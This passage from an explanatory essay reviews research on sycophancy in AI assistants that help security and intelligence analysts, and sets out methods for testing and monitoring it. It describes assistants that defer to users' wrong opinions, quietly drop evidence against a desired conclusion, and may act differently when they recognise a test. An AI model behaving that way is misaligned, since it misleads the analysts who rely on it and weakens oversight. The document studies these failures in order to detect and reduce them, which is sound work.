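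The tool keeps the documents' contents separate from the argument the analyst is building. It records whether each part came from a document or was added later by someone, and it adds the language model's suggestions to the argument only when the analyst accepts them. The analyst can also compare rival claims in a table based on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), with the most diagnostic evidence at the top, or exclude a source to see what support the conclusion loses.

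In one demonstration, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The tool finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against it, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. No document states that the results should carry over to people, so the tool marks that assumption as inferred. Another demonstration compares two forecasts about whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence describes conditions that both forecasts assume, so it doesn't favour either one.

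Vink and colleagues wrote these demonstrations themselves and gathered feedback from four professionals in consulting, product development, law and immunology. They did not measure whether the tool made anyone's conclusions more accurate. The model could also bias the table, because it proposes how each item bears on each claim, and an analyst can accept only the suggestions that support her view.

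Few triage analysts have time to build such a map, but they could keep a short log of who first proposed the hypothesis, when, and whether the assistant had seen it before giving its verdict. A reviewer could then tell whether the assistant had reached the hypothesis independently or might have just repeated it. In the Iraq case, similar records might have shown readers of the President's briefings that several reports came from one source.

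### Teaching the people who use it

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines sycophancy in AI systems that help military staff choose targets and plan operations. Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, expects it to strengthen officers' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organisations trust the systems too much in the long term. He argues that technical remedies will not be enough because designers can never remove sycophancy completely, so armed forces must also train users and adopt procedures that limit the damage when it occurs.

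The Asser Institute's summary, *Digital yes-men*, gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. It says developers can train models on exchanges that challenge wrong assumptions and penalise inaccurate agreement. Officers can learn to avoid wording that invites agreement.

The argument is sound about technical remedies, because every one tested so far leaves some sycophancy or creates a new problem. The evidence is mixed on whether training can solve the problems that remain.

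*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) came closest to testing Kwik's proposal. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave out personal assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

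After the specific training, the assistant was much less likely to put a user's wrong choices in the same positions on its own list. It still repeated about as many of those wrong choices as before, and the final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. With only 60 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Warnings alone seem to do little to reduce the influence of sycophantic AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted it slightly less, but they were not significantly less convinced that they were right or significantly more willing to make amends.

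Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning roughly halved how far a chatbot that argued with them moved their political views. If people find it easier to resist an argument against their opinion than one in favour of it, a warning may help less against sycophancy.

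Military education looks more promising, though the comparison is weak. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after receiving advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to accept mistaken AI advice as members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to the public.

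The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public had also taken part three years earlier, and West Point's training wasn't randomly assigned. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training caused the difference. The advice also didn't depend on the cadets' first answers, so the experiment tested automation bias rather than sycophancy.

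For now, a SOC has better reason to train analysts in a procedure, such as recording a verdict and asking an open question, than to rely on them to notice flattery.

### Lost knowledge, lost time and ignored objections

Blinding needs to hide only the analyst's opinions about the present case from the assistant. The most serious objection to blinding is that the analyst may know something useful. In the university SOC, analysts knew that students often ran Cloudflare tunnels, and an assistant without that information would keep flagging harmless ones. This knowledge applies to every such alert, so the SOC can give it to the assistant in advance.

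Analysts should also give the assistant the facts of the case, with their source. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3 8B corrected 54 per cent of its errors when shown a reference note, but 40 per cent when the user presented the same note as her own belief. "Call to manager, 10.40: confirms he is in Lisbon" may therefore work better than "I think he's in Lisbon".

The analyst loses little by withholding her hunch from the assistant at first, because she can add it after the blinded verdict and see whether it changes the decision. In the login example, the assistant estimates a 23 per cent chance of an attack. If her hunch that the login is harmless has a likelihood ratio of 2, the chance falls to about 13 per cent, and she should still escalate. Closing the alert would require a ratio of about 6.

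The extra steps take time. In the medical trial, doctors who answered before consulting the AI took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. That delay is tolerable for a case that takes over ten minutes, but 92 seconds would add about a fifth to the 7.6 minutes that one analyst in the university SOC typically spent on a ticket. A SOC could reduce the delay by running the blinded check before the analyst opens the alert and asking the analyst only for a verdict and a percentage. It could also use the procedure only for alerts that the analyst is about to close, where a mistake is least likely to be noticed.

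Blinding also produces more objections, and analysts may learn to skim them. In the invented example, the assistant's disagreements rise from 155 to 344 per 1,000 alerts, but 77 per cent are right in both cases. This is an advantage over an assistant told to object, whose objections become less reliable as they become more frequent.

Attacks are rarer among real alerts. Suppose only 20 in 1,000 alerts are attacks and the analyst thinks they are all harmless. The same blinded assistant would object to about 18 of the attacks and 109 of the harmless alerts, so only one objection in seven would be right. Each would still be worth escalating at the costs assumed earlier, but an analyst who had just read six mistaken objections might not read the next one. The assistant can make that less likely by starting with the fact behind its objection. An analyst can read "This device is not one of his"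 in a second or two and check it with one phone call.

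## How to test an assistant for this failure

A SOC that hides the analyst's opinion from its assistant, or changes the assistant's instructions, needs to know whether the change worked. Existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, measure how well an assistant investigates. None of those described here appears to vary what the user believes, so a SOC would have to add that variation itself.

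### What existing benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks test whether a model can find facts in a large body of logs. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, with the answers spread across 57 tables of the company's logs. A model scores 1 for a correct answer and a fraction of a point for finding an intermediate step. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606.

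*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incident investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering an average of 82 per cent of the questions about each incident, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25. Triage looked easier, with GPT-5 giving the right verdict on 98 of 100 network alerts from one dataset and 34 of 35 from another.

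Each of those alerts came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* made GPT-4.1 search for evidence in the logs of a replayed four-day attack. With five common ways of organising its reasoning, the model missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the 225 attack alerts. With a sixth, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, it missed 3 per cent and sent 18 per cent of all alerts to analysts. GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5, so the need to search explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

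An agent can also reach a correct verdict after a thin investigation. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the relevant facts an agent found beyond those in the alert. Their own agent, built at Amazon Web Services, recognised 97 per cent of attacks and dismissed 73 per cent of harmless alerts. In the attack cases, it found only 42 per cent of the new facts that security engineers expected.

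Other benchmarks cover related skills. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. *SecRespond* (2026) tested how 23 models respond to a break-in and found that they reliably discovered problems an alert had pointed to but struggled to look further unprompted. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can find attackers by searching through logs. No model passed, and the best one met the required standard on five of 13 types of attacker behaviour.

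*Before the Action*, by Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), presents the closest benchmark for generating hypotheses. They took 988 cases from finished documents, such as accident reports and research papers, removed the conclusions and asked 15 models what might explain or follow from the facts. Another model then compared the answers in pairs to produce chess-style ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 1,654 and 1,653, while the hypotheses in the original documents scored 1,591. The cases include computer failures but not the attribution of attacks.

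Newer models have since replaced most of those in these tests, so the scores probably understate what current assistants can do.

Jajodia and colleagues came nearest to varying the user's belief when they rewrote questions that gave too much away. One question asked which address was responsible for "the port scan activity", a search for ways into a computer. GPT-4o-mini relied on the volume of traffic and named the wrong machine. When the researchers asked instead whether there was evidence of scanning, and if so from where, it examined the pattern of connections and named the right one. In another case the assumption helped. When the question mentioned a PHP file, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a web address that an attacker had visited, but it missed the address when the question left the file out. These are single examples, but they show why a test needs correct user opinions as well as wrong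 ones.

### Choosing the cases

The best test cases are closed ones whose outcome somebody established without relying on the original verdict. For example, a manager may have confirmed that an employee was abroad, or a forensic investigation may have found an intruder's malware. Closed alerts that nobody has rechecked are unsuitable.

Each case file should contain only what an analyst could have seen at the time. In a SOC, the closing note, the ticket's status or a later password reset could reveal the answer. Zhong and colleagues had one model remove the conclusions and another check for leaks. Human experts then approved 92 per cent of a sample of 60 cases.

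Many SOCs have too few confirmed attacks for a test. Begimher and colleagues addressed this by replaying patterns from past incidents in purpose-built cloud accounts. Where the original alert had been harmless, they carried out real attack steps in the same setting. One engineer labelled each case and another reviewed it, and they disagreed on about 8 per cent of cases before discussion. A SOC that stages its own attacks can still expect some doubtful labels.

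### Changing only the opinion

For each case, the tester starts several new conversations with the same evidence. One contains no opinion. In the others, the tester adds "I think this is harmless" or "I think this is an attack", so that one opinion is right and the other wrong.

The tester can then vary the speaker's certainty ("it might be" or "I'm sure it is") and rank ("I'm new on Tier 1" or "I run this SOC"). Two opinions, two levels of certainty and two ranks make eight versions of each case, plus the neutral one, so 200 cases require 1,800 runs.

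A test should word each opinion in more than one way. Botas and colleagues used two models to write their test prompts, and every assistant scored 8 to 22 points more sycophantic in conversation on one model's prompts than on the other's. Some versions should also ask the assistant to write a closing note, since assistants defer more when they have a task to complete.

A useful additional version reveals what the user wants but not what the user believes, such as "We need to clear this queue before the audit". *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) warns that a model can resist stated beliefs and still shift its analysis towards a desired outcome, and a test of beliefs alone would miss that shift.

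Models also change their answers for no apparent reason. Jajodia and colleagues ran tasks three times with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and the results still varied. Running the neutral version twice shows how many verdicts change even when the prompt contains no opinion.

The tester should run the cases both with a fixed file of evidence and with the assistant searching the logs itself, because only the second setup can show how the user's opinion affects the search.

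### What to measure

The main measure is whether the verdict changes between the neutral version and the version with the opinion. A change from right to wrong is harmful, and a change from wrong to right is helpful. This follows the counterfactual standard set out earlier, which *THESIS-MoE* (2026) also uses when it defines sycophancy as a change caused by the stated belief.

The tester should keep the cases that the assistant gets wrong in the neutral version. Without them, no change in an answer could be helpful, and every random change would count as harm.

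An assistant can change the balance of evidence it presents while keeping the same verdict. Before the test, experts list the facts for and against each explanation. Suppose the neutral reply about the Portugal login mentions the home broadband address, the unfamiliar device and the empty calendar. Only the broadband address supports travel. If the reply to "I think he's travelling" drops the calendar, the share of facts supporting travel rises from a third to a half. The tester should also record whether the reply mentions the most diagnostic fact, which here is the device.

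When the assistant does its own searching, the tester can count the searches that might have disproved the analyst's view. Searches that find nothing are especially worth checking. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that, in one of its five approaches, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6 per cent of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3 per cent when at least one did. If the analyst's opinion narrows the search, the assistant could therefore wrongly dismiss an attack even if it fairly reads every record it finds.

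To measure changes in confidence, the tester can ask for a probability and calculate the change in log-odds. If the assistant puts the chance of an attack at 23 per cent when the prompt contains no opinion and 10 per cent when it includes the opinion "harmless", its log-odds have fallen by about 1. Both figures are above the earlier threshold of 5 per cent, so a test that recorded only "close" or "escalate" would miss the shift.

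Assistants often express confidence in words. Botas and colleagues had two models read each reply and estimate how much its writer would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true. They discarded replies on which the two estimates differed by more than 20 cents. The models' estimates correlated at 0.77 with those of human readers.

Simply asking a model to label replies as sycophantic is less reliable. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), one judge labelled 6.67 per cent of a set of replies as sycophantic, and another labelled 35.30 per cent of the same set. The judges seemed to differ over noncommittal answers, and one also gave the label to a correct statement that camels' humps store fat, not water. A SOC can avoid much of this disagreement and error by making the assistant choose its verdict from fixed options and having a person check a sample of the labels on other replies. *Reporting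 Under Pressure* (2026) also records changes of fact separately from changes of tone, so that an answer that only becomes more polite does not count as a different one.

### A worked example

Suppose a SOC tests its assistant on 100 real attacks, and the assistant flags 90 when the analyst gives no opinion but only 72 when the analyst calls the activity harmless.

| | Flagged after "harmless" | Missed after "harmless" |
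|---|---|---|
| Flagged with no opinion | 70 | 20 |
| Missed with no opinion | 2 | 8 |

The opinion made 20 verdicts worse and two better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 78 verdicts that stayed the same and asks whether the 22 changes are too one-sided to be chance. If the opinion had no effect, random changes would go each way about equally often, so the SOC would expect 11 of each. The statistic is the square of the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

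(20 − 2)² ÷ (20 + 2) = 324 ÷ 22 ≈ 14.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2, in either direction, about once in 8,000 tests.

The pairing matters because the totals don't show how individual verdicts changed. If 28 verdicts had become worse and ten better, the assistant would still have flagged 90 and then 72. But the statistic would fall to 8.5, and the SOC would know that the assistant was also much less stable.

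A large test statistic does not mean a large effect. The effect here is a fall of 18 percentage points in detection, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9.5 to 26.5. A small SOC that tests only 20 attacks could miss a serious problem. At the same rates, it might see four harmful changes and no helpful ones, and a split that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

The test assumes that the cases are independent. A hundred alerts from one intrusion provide much less evidence than a hundred separate intrusions. The 794 cases that Begimher and colleagues used came from 129 incident patterns, so any analysis of them should group them by pattern.

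The same counts can reveal faults other than sycophancy. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, one method made GPT-4.1 review its own verdicts. The review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, although no user had objected.

### Why harmless alerts belong in the test

If a test included only real attacks, an assistant that flagged everything would score perfectly and never give way. A developer could also appear to fix the assistant in the example by making it more suspicious of every alert. The SOC would discover the problem only when its analysts had to deal with the false alarms.

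The SOC should therefore repeat the test on 100 harmless alerts, using the same opinions. Suppose it gets these results:

| Alerts that the assistant flags | No opinion | "Harmless" | "Attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real attacks | 90 | 72 | 97 |
| 100 harmless alerts | 20 | 4 | 45 |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 170 | 168 | 152 |

Saying "harmless" barely changes the number of correct verdicts, because the 16 fewer false alarms almost offset the 18 extra missed attacks. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the opinion did not matter. Saying "attack" seems to help on the real attacks, but it more than doubles the false alarms.

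The SOC then has to apply its own base rate and its own estimate of the harm from each kind of error. If 20 in every 1,000 alerts are attacks and the analyst says "harmless" every time, the assistant will miss about four more attacks and raise 157 fewer false alarms. Even if a missed attack is twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, this reduces total harm. A stricter threshold for every alert would again be a more consistent way to make that trade.

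### Separating sycophancy from justified deference

An assistant is sometimes justified in moving towards the analyst's view. Shapira and colleagues argue that the justification depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right. The tester therefore has to control what the analyst's opinion is based on.

In one version, the analyst could write, "I've only read the alert's title, but I think it's harmless." The assistant has read the title too, so the analyst's opinion should barely change its estimate.

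Another version of the prompt could say that the analyst knows the staff well and give her record. Suppose that, among alerts whose logs look alike, she calls 80 per cent of the harmless ones and 20 per cent of the attacks harmless. When she calls an alert harmless, her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of harmless, so an assistant that starts at a 23 per cent chance of attack should move to about 7 per cent. If it moves to 2 per cent, it has given her opinion too much weight. Her record must come from alerts with similar logs because the assistant has already taken the logs into account.

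A third version supplies a new fact, such as "I rang his manager at 10.40 and he is in Lisbon, using a new phone." Here the assistant should change its estimate substantially, and refusing to is a failure.

The tester can also attribute the same opinion to someone else, as Atwell and colleagues did, to see how much of the assistant's shift depends on the opinion being the user's. It also helps to separate cases where the assistant was nearly certain from those where it was undecided. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty. Moving from 50 to 60 per cent when there is little evidence is less worrying than abandoning a clear case.

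A test that never presents a new fact that justifies changing the answer would favor assistants that never change their answers. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to be sycophantic, the models followed the user less often, but they also followed reliable sources less often. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). A SOC that adds such an instruction should check that its analysts can still correct the assistant.

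### A trial with analysts

A SOC or a university would need to run a trial to learn what analysts do after reading the assistant's reply. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle is a good starting point because it measured both whether people found the answer and how confident they became. A trial for SOCs should add a group of people working without an assistant, which their study lacked.

Each analyst could investigate 24 past alerts, half of them attacks. Every alert would come with a handover note in which an invented colleague from the previous shift suggests an explanation. The notes would be wrong for half the attacks and half the harmless alerts, so analysts could not do well by always accepting or rejecting them. After reading each note, analysts would record a verdict and a probability, then investigate the alert and record both again.

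The researchers would randomly assign analysts to work with no assistant, the standard assistant, or a modified one that sees neither the note nor the first verdict. All three groups would have their normal search tools. Comparing the standard assistant with no assistant would show whether it is worth having, and comparing the two assistants would show whether the change helps.

The trial should measure four outcomes:

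- Accuracy, with missed attacks and false alarms counted separately. The researchers should also separate the alerts with correct notes, because a change that protects analysts from bad notes might make them ignore good ones.
- Calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as the analyst's probabilities imply. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, captures calibration and also rewards telling attacks from harmless alerts. An analyst who gives a real attack a 10 per cent chance scores 0.81, while one who gives it 40 per cent scores 0.36, and lower is better.
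- Disconfirming queries, meaning checks that could have ruled out the note's explanation. Experts would list these for each alert before the trial, and the logs would show who made them.
- Time, because a safer procedure that analysts abandon when they are busy will not protect anyone.

The most important comparison is how often analysts in each group miss the six attacks labelled harmless in the note. If they miss 30 per cent with the standard assistant and 20 per cent with the modified one, the researchers need about 290 such decisions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At six per analyst, that means 49 analysts per group, or 147 across the three groups, slightly fewer than the 167 in Microsoft's phishing trial. The study would actually need more analysts than this, because decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar.

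At ten minutes per alert, each analyst would spend four hours on the trial. Attacks would also be far more common than in a real queue, which might make everyone more vigilant. The researchers could add harmless alerts to make the queue more realistic, but the trial would then take even longer. They should use copies of old alerts, never live ones, and tell the analysts afterwards that the notes were planted.

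A similar trial could test intelligence analysts on written assessments, with reviewers who do not know which assistant the writer used. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) drew on 13 sets of guidelines and on interviews with 15 practitioners to write a checklist for scoring SOC reports. Its checks for accurate facts and explicit assumptions would be useful here, but it also rewards a clear and persuasive conclusion, which a sycophantic assistant could be good at writing. The reviewers should therefore score persuasiveness and calibration separately.

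### Monitoring after release

Once analysts are using the assistant, the SOC can repeat the paired test on live work. For a random sample of alerts, software sends the same evidence to the assistant in a separate conversation, with the analyst's opinion removed or reversed. The SOC can see whether the verdict changes without knowing which verdict is correct. If the assistant agreed with the analyst that an alert was harmless but escalates it when the analyst's opinion is removed, a second analyst should review the alert.

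This check cannot find attacks that the assistant would have missed anyway. To find those attacks, the SOC has to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts without showing the reviewer the original verdict. If 1 per cent of closed alerts were attacks, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. Reviewing all 300 would take 50 hours at ten minutes each, so a small SOC might spread the work over several months.

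The SOC should repeat the original test whenever the supplier updates the model, because an update can make an assistant more sycophantic, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did. It should also retest when the assistant gets new instructions, search tools or stored information about analysts. If the SOC runs the old and new versions on the same cases, it can compare them with McNemar's test. It should decide beforehand how many harmful changes it will accept, because staff may be tempted to excuse a bad result once the new version is ready.

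Suppliers could do some of this testing. Microsoft (2025) announced plans for benchmarks based on the threats in each customer's own systems. These benchmarks would be much more useful for detecting sycophancy if they varied the analyst's opinion.

### What the tests cannot settle

Intelligence analysts often never learn who carried out an attack, so a tester cannot count harmful and helpful changes in the assistant's answers. The tester can still reverse the analyst's opinion and see whether the assistant names a different group. This measures how much the answer depends on the opinion, not whether the answer is right, so an assistant that always blamed the same group would pass. Invented cases have known answers, though they may leave out the confusion that makes real attribution difficult. The conclusions of old reports are a poor substitute for known answers. Zhong and colleagues found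 that three models' hypotheses were rated higher than those from the original documents, though another model did the rating.

A model's training data may also include information about the test cases. The model could reject a wrong opinion about Olympic Destroyer because the indictment was in that data, then accept one about an unfamiliar attack. Jajodia and colleagues reworded their cases, removed names and renamed files to make them harder to recognise. They also tried seven challenges published after the training cutoffs of two of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 per cent on these, compared with 71 on the main benchmark, and GPT-4o scored 37, compared with 58. The researchers concluded that leaked test cases had little influence because the models ranked in the same order on both sets. But the lower scores could reflect either leaks or harder questions. A SOC is safer using its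 own recent cases and keeping them private.

Disguising the cases can make them look like an exercise, as with a file called "capture.pcap" about "an employee" at "a company". A model that recognises a test might be more careful than usual. Shapira and colleagues found that models deferred to the user about as much when only a private grader would see the answer, which is mildly reassuring. However, they told the models in both conditions that they would be scored on factual correctness, so neither condition resembled ordinary work. Rerunning live alerts is a better check because nothing in the alerts marks them as a test.

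Secrecy makes testing harder for intelligence agencies. They cannot send classified cases to an outside company, and the people who could judge an assessment may not have permission to read its sources. An agency can run the tests on its own isolated systems and publish only the counts, but outsiders then cannot check the labels or the choice of cases. Agencies could instead share the procedure and a set of invented cases, so each could compare its assistant with the others' before testing it on secret material.
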